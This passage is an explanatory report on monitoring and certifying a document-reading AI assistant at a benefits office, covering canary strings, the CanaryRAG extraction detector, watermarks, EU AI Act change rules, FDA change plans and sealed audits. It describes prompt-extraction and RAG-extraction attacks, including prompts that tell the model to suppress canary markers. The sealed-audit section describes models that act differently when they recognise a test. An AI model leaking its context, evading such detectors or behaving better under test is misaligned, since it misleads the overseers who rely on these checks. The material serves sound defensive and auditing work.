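A random string can serve as a marker for leaked text. Software only has to search each answer for the string, but the model may reveal the surrounding text without it. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested this kind of check in two open-source security tools, Vigil and Rebuff. Both tools put a random string before the developer's standing instructions to the model. If the string appears in an answer, the tool reports that a user has made the model reveal those instructions.

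The researchers wrote 11,000 prompts in 11 classes, all of which had made their test assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, reveal its instructions. With default settings, Vigil's canary check caught none of these leaks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any class. The model repeated its instructions but left out the canary string.

Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not treat the string as part of its instructions. Vigil also surrounds the string with symbols that look like code comment markers, which may have led the model to skip it. Moving Vigil's string into the middle of the instructions made no difference. For Rebuff, Gakh and Bahsi added a sentence telling the model that the string was a secret to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. The check then caught between 41% and 94% of leaks, depending on the class.

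GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones may handle the string differently. The more lasting problem is that no alarm goes off whether the canary is broken or the system isn't leaking, so someone who installed Vigil and saw no alarms for a year would have learned nothing. Before relying on a canary, the office should deliberately cause the fault in a test copy and confirm that the alarm goes off, and repeat this test whenever it changes the model.

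### CanaryRAG's two paths

CanaryRAG, a detector for systems that search private documents, runs a check like this with every question. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* to stop people from reconstructing a private library by repeatedly getting the assistant to copy out what it retrieves. They took the idea from stack canaries, which are values that software places in memory next to important data. A program working normally never changes these values, so a changed value shows that something has written where it shouldn't.

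After the retriever has picked its chunks, CanaryRAG inserts short random strings into them, by default at the start of sentences. The library itself doesn't change. The system then runs two paths at the same time:

- On the target path, the main model answers the user's question from the marked chunks. The strings have nothing to do with the question, so none should appear. Software holds back each piece of the answer until it has checked it together with the next piece, in case a string is split between them.
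- On the oracle path, a smaller model receives one marked chunk and the user's message, along with an order to copy the chunk out in full. This time the strings should appear, and in most settings the software allows one to be missing.

The user gets the answer only if both paths behave as expected. The oracle path is meant to catch attackers who know about the strings. If a message tells the model to leave out any odd markers, the target path looks clean, but the smaller model gets the same message and is likely to leave them out as well. Its copy then contains too few strings, and the system blocks the answer.

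Xie and colleagues measured how many attacks the detector caught on an assistant that answers from medical conversations:

| Attack | Target path alone | Both paths |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request to copy the text | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| A request that also tells the model to suppress the strings | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| A request for the text in disguised form | 23.4% | 95.6% |

They also ran two published attack methods, with up to 1,500 attempts each, against three assistants with 500 chunks apiece. The attacks recovered 50% to 97% of the chunks without a defence and 0.2% to 8.8% with CanaryRAG, even though the researchers let the attacker continue after being detected.

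On ordinary questions, the detector raised false alarms 0.08% to 0.15% of the time. At the higher rate, an assistant that gives 2,000 answers a day would interrupt about three people a day, and if one message in 10,000 is an attack, about 15 of every 16 alarms would be false. Xie and colleagues therefore suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. If false alarms are independent and occur 0.15% of the time, someone who sends 20 ordinary messages has about a four in a million chance of setting off three.

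They may not be independent in a benefits office. A carer preparing an appeal has good reason to ask repeatedly for the exact wording of a rule, and a model that quotes the rule may quote the strings too. Xie and colleagues, who published the method at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, say it does not need to protect public texts such as laws. The office should put strings only in confidential material, such as notes on individual cases.

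Even there, the detector looks for large-scale copying, so it may miss a private fact revealed in a short answer that contains no canary string, such as a reply to "Does Mrs Patel have a second job?" The model also has to be trustworthy. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that when someone had tampered with a model before delivery, three detectors, including CanaryRAG, reduced the success rate of leaks by at most 10 percentage points.

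### Flipping a coin to measure a leak

An answer can also reveal that a document is present without quoting from it. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measures this for systems that learn a task from private examples in the prompt. Before each run, a coin flip decides whether a canary replaces one of the examples. An auditor who doesn't know the result asks a question designed to reveal the canary, then guesses from the output whether it was there. The test has found no leak if the guesses are right half the time, and a complete leak if they are always right.

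Choi and colleagues tried three types of canary: random strings of hexadecimal characters (0–9 and a–f), words that are rare in the data, and false facts such as "The sun rises from the west." The random strings worked best overall. They then tested two kinds of defence, instructing the model to keep secrets and using GPT-5 to screen answers for leaks. Against the GPT-5 screen, an ordinary attack that asked for any private content did little better than guessing. The canary test still found a complete leak, because it only had to detect a measurable change in the output.

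The same guesses can test a mathematical promise of privacy. Under differential privacy, changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If the auditor reports a canary in a share TPR of the runs that contain one and a share FPR of those that don't, then, leaving the allowance aside,

ε ≥ the larger of ln(TPR / FPR) and ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))

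Suppose the auditor reports a canary in 60% of the runs that contain one and 10% of the runs that don't. Then ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8. With enough runs to rule out chance, this would disprove a supplier's claim that ε is 1. A low bound wouldn't prove the claim, because a better question might have revealed the canary.

The benefits office could use the coin flip for its planted instructions too. If an instruction asks for a shorter reply, a short reply proves little, since the assistant might have written one anyway. Running the same emails with and without the instruction shows how much it changes the replies.

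### Finding copies in other systems

Liu and colleagues plant invented documents in a collection so that its owner can check whether another company's assistant is searching a copy of it. For each one, a language model records the topic, style and length of a real document, invents names that suit the topic, and describes how they are connected. A second model then writes the invented document with a hidden watermark. The owner also keeps a question that can be answered only from that document.

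To make the watermark, software secretly divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, called green and red, and makes green words slightly more likely as the model writes. An assistant that answers from the article tends to reuse its words, so its answer also contains more green words than chance would produce. If G of the T words in the answers are green, the test score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

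Suppose 57.5% of the words are green. A single 100-word answer then gives a z of 1.5, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Twelve such answers joined together give a z of 5.2, which would occur by chance about once in ten million tries. The owner therefore has to ask several questions.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a collection of medical documents hidden among about 8 million web documents. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 1% of innocent systems. The test detected the copy 29% of the time with one question, 85% with four, and every time with twelve. When the suspected assistant was instructed not to copy text word for word, detecting the copy every time took fourteen questions. An earlier method, which rewrites the whole collection with a watermark, caught 79% of copies with twelve questions. It also reduced correct answers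 about Chinese poems from 91% to 72%, whereas planting extra documents left them unchanged.

Invented names make these documents easy to find, but also easier to expose, since a company could check whether the names exist. Liu and colleagues suggest using real names instead, though this makes the documents somewhat harder to retrieve. A later method, *Knowledge-Infused Multi-Bit Watermarking for RAG Knowledge Bases*, puts part of a longer code in each planted text. If each licensed customer's copy had a different code, the owner could perhaps tell whose copy had leaked.

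A customer may also want to know whether the company that hosts a model has trained it on the customer's documents. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, put a rare marker in some documents and gave good ratings to answers about them that used an unusual style, such as a short row of emoji. If the company trains on these conversations with the documents included, the model should become slightly more likely to use that style when it meets the marker. The researchers trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without, and planted canaries in 1% of the examples. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents, the test detected 67% of those trained with them in question answering and 60% in summarising meetings. The 67% is uncertain, with an interval from 33% to 77%. A positive result is enough to justify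 asking the company questions, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

### Laboratory results and live services

In all of these experiments, the researchers built or trained the systems they tested. Xie and colleagues used 500 chunks for each assistant, while GOV.UK Chat's index had about 700,000. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz call their work a feasibility study, not a ready-made audit. None of the experiments measured how many alarms staff would have to investigate in a service with real users, or how many real faults the canaries would miss. The false-alarm rates are the least likely to carry over to such a service, since they depend on what ordinary people ask.

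The evidence is even weaker for the two tests that would help the benefits office most, freshness probes and harmless planted instructions, because none of these studies tried either one. The 14% limit follows from probability alone, but only comparing the probes with real updates would show whether they are representative. The office could do this by choosing twenty real edits each month and checking by hand whether the system's answers reflect them.

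### Keeping canaries harmless

A canary in the live library can reach the public. The retriever might pick the Alderwick page when a carer asks for a reference number, and the assistant might then give the carer a number that belongs to no one. The office could let only a test account see the canaries, but the test would then use a different search filter from carers' questions. It is probably better to leave the dated pages in the live library, with harmless contents, and to keep planted instructions in a separate inbox.

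Invented documents meant to detect copying need more care because they have to pass as real. If the office planted a page about a fictional allowance, another company's chatbot might copy it and tell a carer to apply for the allowance. An invented leaflet title would be safer.

Canaries that are easy to recognise also lose their value. A supplier that knows which twenty pages are canaries could make sure they are always indexed first. It might do this without meaning to cheat, if it uses those pages to check its own repairs. A model may also behave differently with a document that looks like a test. The office should replace some of the canaries regularly and keep the list secret from the people whose work it is checking.

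That list should give each canary's location, question, expected answer, owner and removal date, so that nobody mistakes a canary for real policy. To retire one, staff delete the page and ask its question again. The assistant should say that it doesn't know. If it still gives the old answer, the deleted text survives, perhaps in the index or in a saved note. Text from real pages that the office thought it had deleted may survive in the same way.

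## The view that assessors should approve a planned range of change

The benefits office would need a new approval almost every day if every edit to its library required one. Advocates of planned change propose that assessors examine the editing process once, rather than approve each edit. The company that supplies the assistant describes the changes it expects, how staff will test them and which results are acceptable. Assessors approve that range, and they reassess the system only if a change falls outside it.

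The EU AI Act and American rules on medical devices both contain a version of this idea. Lawmakers wrote them with changing models in mind, so applying them to a changing library takes some interpretation. The Act doesn't bind a British office that serves only people in Britain, so suppose that an office in an EU country uses the same assistant under the same benefit rules.

### What a conformity assessment examines

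The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, which it defines partly through a list of uses called Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the list covers access to essential services. Its entry on public benefits covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility. An assistant that tells a carer "no, you can't claim" comes close to evaluating eligibility, but its supplier could argue that it only explains published rules and that caseworkers decide the claims.

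In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider a similar case, a customer-service agent that searches a knowledge base. They classify it as mainly subject to transparency duties, but as high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. If the benefits assistant falls outside the list, it needs no conformity assessment, even if it misleads many carers. Suppose its supplier treats it as high-risk.

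The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but the supplier has to reach a level appropriate to the system's purpose and declare it in the instructions for use.

For most uses in Annex III, the supplier carries out the assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list that can involve an outside assessment body. The benefits supplier's own staff would therefore check that its quality management meets the Act's rules, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

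The supplier then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. By adding the mark, the supplier takes responsibility for its claim that the system meets the legal requirements. In this case no public body has tested the assistant beforehand, although national authorities can investigate it later. The mark does not include a failure rate or the date of the documents used in testing.

### When a change requires a new assessment

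Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification, which is the kind of change that requires a new assessment. A change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if

- the supplier did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and
- it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system.

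A planned change therefore never meets the definition, and neither does an unplanned change with no effect on compliance or purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the same office keeps using the system. Recital 128, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, describes the modified system as a new AI system and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a modification.

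A new assessment can build on earlier work. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) explains that the concept comes from older EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on that law, a manufacturer can reuse tests and documents for anything the modification does not affect. The guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

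Calling a change a substantial modification still has serious consequences, because whoever makes it takes on the supplier's legal duties. If the benefits office connected an unplanned source itself, it could become responsible for the new assessment. Under the *Digital Omnibus*, the original supplier would have to give the office its technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

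Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system or its performance are not substantial if the supplier determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, learning means automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. Schnurr gives the example of a system whose performance changes as it learns from users, and adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

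Article 72 requires post-market monitoring between assessments. The supplier has to collect and study evidence on the system's performance throughout its life and use it to check that the system still complies. For a document-reading assistant, the customer, here the benefits office, holds much of this evidence, including the questions, the answers and the edit history. The supplier can't monitor the system properly unless the office shares them.

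### Whether an edited page changes the system

All these rules concern changes to "an AI system", and nothing in the Act settles whether a document library is part of one.

There is a good argument that it is. The Act regulates whole systems as well as certain models, and Schnurr's list of system-level changes that may alter risk includes additional data sources and external tools. Ning and Li's experiment also supports this, because enlarging the searchable collection alone changed the system's answers. But adding a source is a bigger change than correcting a figure in a source the system already searches.

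An edited page could instead count as a new input, like a fresh application in a recruitment tool. The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, from which it produces an output. A retrieved page fits that wording well. On this reading, the supplier changes nothing when the office edits a page. The office has its own duty to keep the input relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls that input. The weakness is that the office could replace the entire library without legally changing the system, as long as the connection stayed the same.

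The Act also gives some support for putting the library in neither category. In its logging rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, it lists the reference database separately from the input data checked against it. A policy library resembles that database because it is a standing collection that the assistant consults for each question. But the Act doesn't explain how to treat changes to a reference database, so the comparison doesn't settle how to treat changes to the library.

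The most workable approach is probably to treat a new connection as a change to the system and an ordinary edit within an approved source as foreseen input. The supplier would then have to state in the first assessment which edits it expects. This approach has little downside even if a court later decides that the library is part of the system, because an edit that the supplier has already planned for cannot be a substantial modification.

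### A model that doesn't learn

The exemption for learning systems is a poor fit for a policy library, because editing the library can change the assistant's answers without the assistant having learned in the sense of Recital 128.

Saved notes fit the exemption more closely. If the assistant records that an officer prefers short replies and writes shorter ones from then on, it has adapted how it carries out a function. The Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues interpret as covering accumulated memory and learning from text in the prompt. Their interpretation supports applying the exemption to saved notes, although the exemption uses the narrower phrase "continue to learn".

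A supplier may not need the exemption, because Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes for every kind of system. The Act also says that the instructions for every high-risk system must list planned changes "if any", with no mention of learning. The exemption could still have a use on this reading, which matters because lawyers usually assume that every provision has an effect. It removes doubt about changes that a learning system makes without anyone deciding to make them, and it requires the supplier to document those changes.

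One of Schnurr's examples supports this broader reading. A company supplies a hospital with a system that estimates the risks of surgery, then releases an update recalibrated on more recent patients. The supplier makes this change, so the system isn't learning by itself. Schnurr still thinks the change probably falls outside the definition of a substantial modification, because a change plan declared in advance covers it.

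The same example shows that a system could get worse even if every supplier kept to its own plan. Two other systems in the hospital use the risk scores, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to set alarm thresholds on the ward. When the update shifts the scores, the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A policy library can pass on changes in the same way. If another department uses AI to summarise new rules and the office stores the summaries, an update to the summarising system changes what the benefits assistant reads and could make its answers worse.

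### Four edits to the benefits assistant

Suppose that the supplier's first assessment covered a library of published guidance and nothing else.

In April, staff replace the old earnings limit with the new one. This change is easy to foresee and does not alter the assistant's purpose. The nearest case in Schnurr's paper is a recruitment tool that its user retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how it treats different groups. Schnurr says guidance should clarify that case, but recommends that routine changes generally stay outside the regime. Correcting a benefit rate should be an easier case than retraining the recruitment tool.

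If staff add the new limit in a memo and leave the old page in place, the assistant gives wrong answers. The edit probably isn't a substantial modification, though, because the supplier planned for staff to add memos. If accuracy falls below what the Act requires, the supplier has to take corrective action, but this wouldn't automatically trigger a new assessment. The carer who receives the wrong answer is protected only if someone notices the error.

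The office then adds a new data source. Housing guidance from the same publisher might fit a plan that allows further official guidance after a full test. Confidential case files would be different because they contain personal data and could move the assistant from explaining rules to judging individual claims. In Schnurr's main recruitment example, a retailer takes a tool meant for outside applicants and uses it to assess its own employees for promotion, feeds it performance and attendance records, and adds video analysis. Schnurr thinks these changes together are likely to be substantial. If the retailer had only extended the tool to more types of job, it would be less clear whether the change was substantial, because the purpose would have grown within the same listed use.

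Connecting the inbox is a bigger step. The Blue Guide's test is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, and both happen here because strangers' emails may contain hidden instructions. Schnurr also points to draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, under which a company assessing an update should consider whether it opens new routes of attack or makes known risks more likely. The draft doesn't govern the AI Act, but its reasoning fits this case well. Connecting the inbox would probably be a substantial modification unless the supplier had assessed inbox access from the start, but each email that arrived afterwards would be an ordinary input.

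Live web access raises the same security problem and makes it harder to say what the supplier foresaw. Any supplier can foresee that web pages will change, but a plan that allows for any change to a page would exclude nothing. A usable plan has to set limits, for example by restricting the assistant to named government sites. The web search company also has duties under the amended Article 25(4), which requires a supplier of tools or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. The company could promise to announce changes to its ranking, but it can't promise anything about what website owners will write.

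Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view of agents that read such sources and act on them, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They advise suppliers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. By that standard, an assistant that reads a logged library is in a much better position than one that browses freely and keeps no record of the pages it reads.

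### Dates, guidelines and standards

The *Digital Omnibus* has postponed the main high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including those that evaluate eligibility for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026, and the EU published them in its Official Journal on 24 July. The amendments did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for learning systems.

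If a supplier puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Editing a benefit rate would hardly count as such a change, but connecting an inbox might. If the system is intended for public authorities, as the benefits office's is, the supplier and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

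The Commission also has to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves suppliers of Annex III systems three months to use it before their deadline.

Guidelines on substantial modification would help more. The European Commission's *Article 96*, a page of the Act's amended text, lists them among the guidelines the Commission must write. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission's AI Office was drafting practical guidance for that year. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming, although the Commission had already published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Schnurr asks for examples of changes that do and don't qualify, like those in EU guidance on medical software. An edited document library would be a good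 example to include.

The first technical standard for the Act, on quality management, is already available. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, announced it in July. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives its users a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that this standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after it was listed.

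A supplier that follows the standard can therefore presume that its quality management meets Article 17 of the Act, including the requirement for procedures to manage modifications. The presumption doesn't extend to accuracy. Separate standards are to cover accuracy and robustness, risk management and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues reported that these were still working drafts in early 2026, with completion planned for the end of the year. This order is slightly awkward for suppliers of document-reading systems, who received an approved way to organise their updates before an approved way to measure how the updates affect the answers.

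### American change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same approach. A company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, the law has let companies instead submit a predetermined change control plan with their first application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

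A plan has three parts. The company first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for gathering data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke on brain scans, and it expects hospitals to buy two new types of scanner. Its plan would specify the scanners, the number of scans to collect from each, and the minimum share of strokes that the retrained software must detect on scans kept out of training. If the new version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

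FDA plans differ from the EU approach in ways that matter for the benefits office. FDA staff review the plan before the company can rely on it, whereas the supplier of a benefits assistant in the EU would write and approve its own. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. A new scanner fits this kind of plan because the company can collect scans before release. A policy library is harder to plan for because nobody can test next year's rules until the government has written them, and the open web is even harder.

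### Controlled documents in drug factories

Drug manufacturing is a closer comparison for the library, because factory staff also work from written instructions that change. Good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines, has long required companies to approve each instruction, record its versions and keep outdated copies out of use. A worker who follows last year's mixing instructions can spoil a batch even if the new ones are in the same room.

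In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to these rules on AI. The draft would require manufacturers to put the tested model, the system around it and the process it supports under change control. After any change, they would have to consider whether to retest, and justify a decision not to. They would also have to check regularly that the model's inputs still resemble those it was tested on.

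For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft accepts only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude large language models from these uses. A factory could still use a retrieval assistant to help staff find a procedure, but a qualified person would have to be responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

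The old rule about superseded copies would help the benefits office more than any of the new rules. If the office managed its policy library the way a drug factory manages its documents, it would have withdrawn or corrected the old Carer's Allowance page on the day the limit rose. This control takes few resources and works whether or not the edit legally counts as a change to the system.

### A change plan for the benefits office

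The supplier and the office could combine these ideas in a plan such as this one, in which all the limits are invented:

| Change | What the plan allows | What needs a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Edited page | A named official approves the edit, removes conflicting text and updates the answer key | Replacing more than a fifth of the library in a month |
| New source | Published guidance on benefits already covered, after a full test | Case files, or guidance for a new kind of decision |
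| Inbox | Reading messages and saving draft replies, if the first assessment covered hostile emails | Sending replies or changing a claim |
| Web | Opening pages on ten listed government sites and saving a copy of each | Searching the open web |

The plan also has to control small losses that add up. Suppose it compares each weekly version of the library only with the previous one and allows accuracy to fall by up to 0.2 percentage points. Every update could pass, yet an assistant that started at 97% might be down to 86.6% after 52 weeks. The office can prevent this by also comparing each version with the originally assessed one, using current answer keys for both.

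Schnurr proposes a similar safeguard for the AI Act. Regulators could require a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. Schnurr acknowledges that this would add to the supplier's costs, but otherwise a supplier could replace an entire system piece by piece without a new assessment. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, provided support or input for the series in which the paper appeared. The proposal goes against the interest such companies have in keeping routine updates outside the rules.

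### A sound process and a wrong answer

A planned range lets the office correct mistakes within that range without a new assessment each time. If every edit required one, staff would have a reason to save up corrections, and carers would keep receiving the old limit in the meantime. Schnurr similarly argues that defining substantial modification too broadly would discourage companies from improving AI systems in general. A plan also requires people to decide what to test before they know the result. Without one, a manager eager to release an update can find a reason to dismiss a bad score.

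The main objection is that the assistant can still give wrong answers even when staff follow an approved process exactly. Suppose the plan requires a test of 100 questions before each update and allows the update if no more than five answers are wrong. An update that leaves the failure rate at 3% passes 92% of the time. One that doubles the rate to 6% still passes 44% of the time. If the office makes four such harmful updates in a year, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes.

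A larger test would catch more of these, but it would still miss failures on questions that nobody thought to include. The plan in the table would have caught the conflict over the earnings limit because it requires staff to remove old text, but that rule was easy to write after seeing the mistake. The next failure might come from a table that the software cuts in half, or from two correct pages that the model combines wrongly, and the plan has no rule against either.

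People who use the assistant may not realise that anything has changed. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls a related problem in medical AI "update opacity", where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A caseworker who found in March that the assistant handled carers' earnings well would go on trusting it in May, and the CE mark would be the same. The office could reduce the problem by telling caseworkers which topics it expects each update to affect.

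Defenders of planned change can correctly reply that a new assessment would have missed many of the same errors, since it also relies on a limited set of questions. Approving a process is therefore a reasonable substitute for repeated assessments, but it isn't evidence that the system's answers are right. The supplier needs results from live use to show that, and Article 72 already requires it to collect them.

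The plan can include a condition, based on those results, under which it lapses. For example, if more than 5% of marked live answers fail, the supplier could lose permission to make further updates under the plan, other than corrections. The Act doesn't require such a numerical condition. Without one, the supplier could keep updating the assistant under an approved plan while its own monitoring showed the answers getting worse.

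## The view that a certificate should state a rate, a scope and an expiry date

An approved change plan can stay in force while the answers get worse, because the approval sets no maximum failure rate and no end date. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a certificate that sets both. The certificate makes a conformance claim, which states that a fixed configuration fails at less than a set rate, under declared conditions, until a set date. The benefits office's certificate might read, "Fewer than 5% of answers wrong, for the usual mix of questions, until 5 April."

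The argument starts from the difference between a model and its use. A benchmark score measures a model under one test procedure, but a legal duty applies to the whole deployment, including the prompts, the tools and what happens when the system fails. The EU's conformity procedure covers the whole system, but deVadoss points out that it sets no confidence level for the result and no limit on the share of certified systems that may be unacceptable.

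All the numerical evidence in the paper comes from simulations and exact calculations, and deVadoss tested no language model or live service. The simulations came after the mathematical results, so they show how large each effect could be under chosen assumptions but don't independently test the theory.

### The parts of a claim

A conformance claim has eight parts. For the benefits assistant they might look like this, with invented details:

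| Part | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration | This model version, with these prompts, tools, memory and resource limits |
| Declared mix of use | 60% questions about benefit rates, 35% about eligibility, 5% about Carer's Allowance |
| Failure limit | Fewer than 5% of answers wrong |
| Certification error | At most a 2.5% chance of certifying an assistant that is at or above the limit |
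| Monitoring error | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm |
| Horizon | The next 60,000 questions, or about 30 days |
| Fallback | Caseworkers answer instead |
| Permitted policies | The assistant may answer or refer a question to a caseworker, but may not decide a claim |

A digital fingerprint identifies the configuration. It is a short code computed from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The office withdraws the claim if the fingerprint no longer matches, if the monitor (an e-process, for example) raises an alarm, or when the horizon ends. Caseworkers then take over until the assistant passes a new audit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) left open when someone should revoke an agent's certificate, given that claims about the agent's behaviour can become outdated. Here the certificate states the conditions for withdrawal in advance.

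The horizon is a number of questions, not days. A calendar date would suit the benefits office better, because the earnings limit rises on 6 April regardless of how many people have asked about it. A certificate that expired on 5 April would have ended before the old answer became wrong.

An end date could also have legal force. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence if it causes the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. deVadoss argues that if regulations required conformance claims, running an assistant past the end date would break such a rule. A court wouldn't have to decide whether the office had behaved reasonably.

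The fallback also has drawbacks. In one simulation, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. Switching to a fallback after an alarm cut the number of failures from about 220 to 41. The fallback failed 1% of the time, so switching avoided 0.19 failures per task on average. It was worthwhile only if the burden of handling a task that way was less than 19% of the harm of a failure. If a long phone queue does a carer more harm than that, the office might do better to leave the faulty assistant running. An incident count that omits the harm from queuing will always make switching off the assistant look like an improvement.

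### What 300 correct answers can support

Suppose an auditor marks 300 answers to questions from the declared mix and finds none wrong. As with the freshness probes, the highest failure rate consistent with this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, as long as people go on asking the declared mix of questions. If the mix changes, the failure rate can rise by at most

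(share of use that moves) × (highest failure rate in any context − lowest failure rate in any context)

A context is a type of task, such as questions about carers' earnings. If 10% of use moves between contexts, and their failure rates differ by up to 50 percentage points, the overall failure rate could rise by up to 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 percentage points. This would raise the limit from about 1% to about 6%.

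| Wrong answers in 300 | 95% limit for the declared mix | 95% limit after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 7.6% |

A case this bad is easy to construct. Suppose the assistant gets half of all questions about carers' earnings wrong and everything else right. If those questions make up 2% of enquiries, it fails 1% of the time. If news of the higher earnings limit raises their share to 12%, it fails 6% of the time. A bigger test would hardly help, because even with 3,000 correct answers out of 3,000, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.1% for the declared mix but still 5.1% after the shift.

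This limit, like the one from Kang and colleagues, covers a change in the questions but not a bad edit to the library, because such an edit can raise the failure rate within a context.

### Easy declarations and untested questions

Since the auditor draws test questions from the declared mix, a supplier has a reason to declare an easy mix. In a simulation of 500 deployments, 421 had true failure rates above the 5% limit. These 421 obtained a certificate about 0.2% of the time when their suppliers declared the real mix, and 46% of the time when the suppliers could choose any mix without a penalty.

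The proposed remedy is to compare the declared mix with the real one afterwards and charge the supplier for the difference. A large enough penalty brought the figure back to about 0.2%, although 12% of suppliers still slightly distorted their declarations. No finite penalty guarantees complete honesty, but a penalty can limit how much extra failure a supplier hides. This requires someone who can see the real questions. In the benefits example, the office sees them all, so it could check its supplier's declaration itself.

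Even an honest declaration gives no protection for questions the audit did not cover. The new paper uses, without proof, a result from an earlier preprint by deVadoss: if the audit misses a share ρ of use, the worst-case regret is at least ρ/2, however precisely the auditor measures the rest. Regret is the extra loss from a decision compared with the best decision that someone who knew the truth could make.

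A simple case shows where the half can come from. Suppose 10% of questions come from carers who live abroad, and the audit included none of them. The assistant might get all of these questions wrong while caseworkers get them all right, or the reverse. If the office sends a share x of these questions to the assistant and the rest to caseworkers, its loss is x × 10% of all questions if the assistant is the bad choice and (1 − x) × 10% if the caseworkers are. An even split limits the larger possible loss to 5%, half of the 10%, and no other split does better. Marking another 10,000 answers on other topics would not lower the 5%.

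### Audits drawn from live traffic

Some language models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The sealed audit is meant to prevent this by hiding which questions count.

Before March begins, an independent auditor picks 400 random numbers between 1 and 60,000, the number of questions the office expects that month. The auditor publishes a code, called a commitment, which is computed from the list and a secret key and reveals nothing about the list. The assistant answers everyone as usual. Afterwards, people grade the answers whose positions are on the list, and the auditor publishes the list and the key so that anyone can use the code to check that the list hasn't changed.

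The assistant cannot distinguish the 400 questions from the others, so its expected failure rate is the same on both. In the paper's example, the limit is a 5% failure rate, and an assistant fails 6% of the time but 60% less often on any question it recognises as a test. An ordinary audit certifies this assistant 74% of the time if the assistant recognises every test question and 9% of the time if it recognises half. A sealed audit certifies it 0.2% of the time. The same 400 marks can also be used to grade whoever predicted the failure rate before release.

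The method requires that people can judge the answers afterwards and that the assistant cannot detect the marking when it answers. The markers must also be independent, because a supplier that controls the marking can pass any audit. If the assistant reads documents, the office must also keep each answer with its date and the text the model received, since an answer that was right on 5 April may be wrong on 6 April.

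The record of questions must also be complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) separates completeness from integrity because an unaltered log can still have entries missing. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that records written only by the audited party cannot show that nothing is missing. If the benefits office numbers its own questions, it could discard a question that got a bad answer before numbering it. The company that runs the app could keep a separate count.

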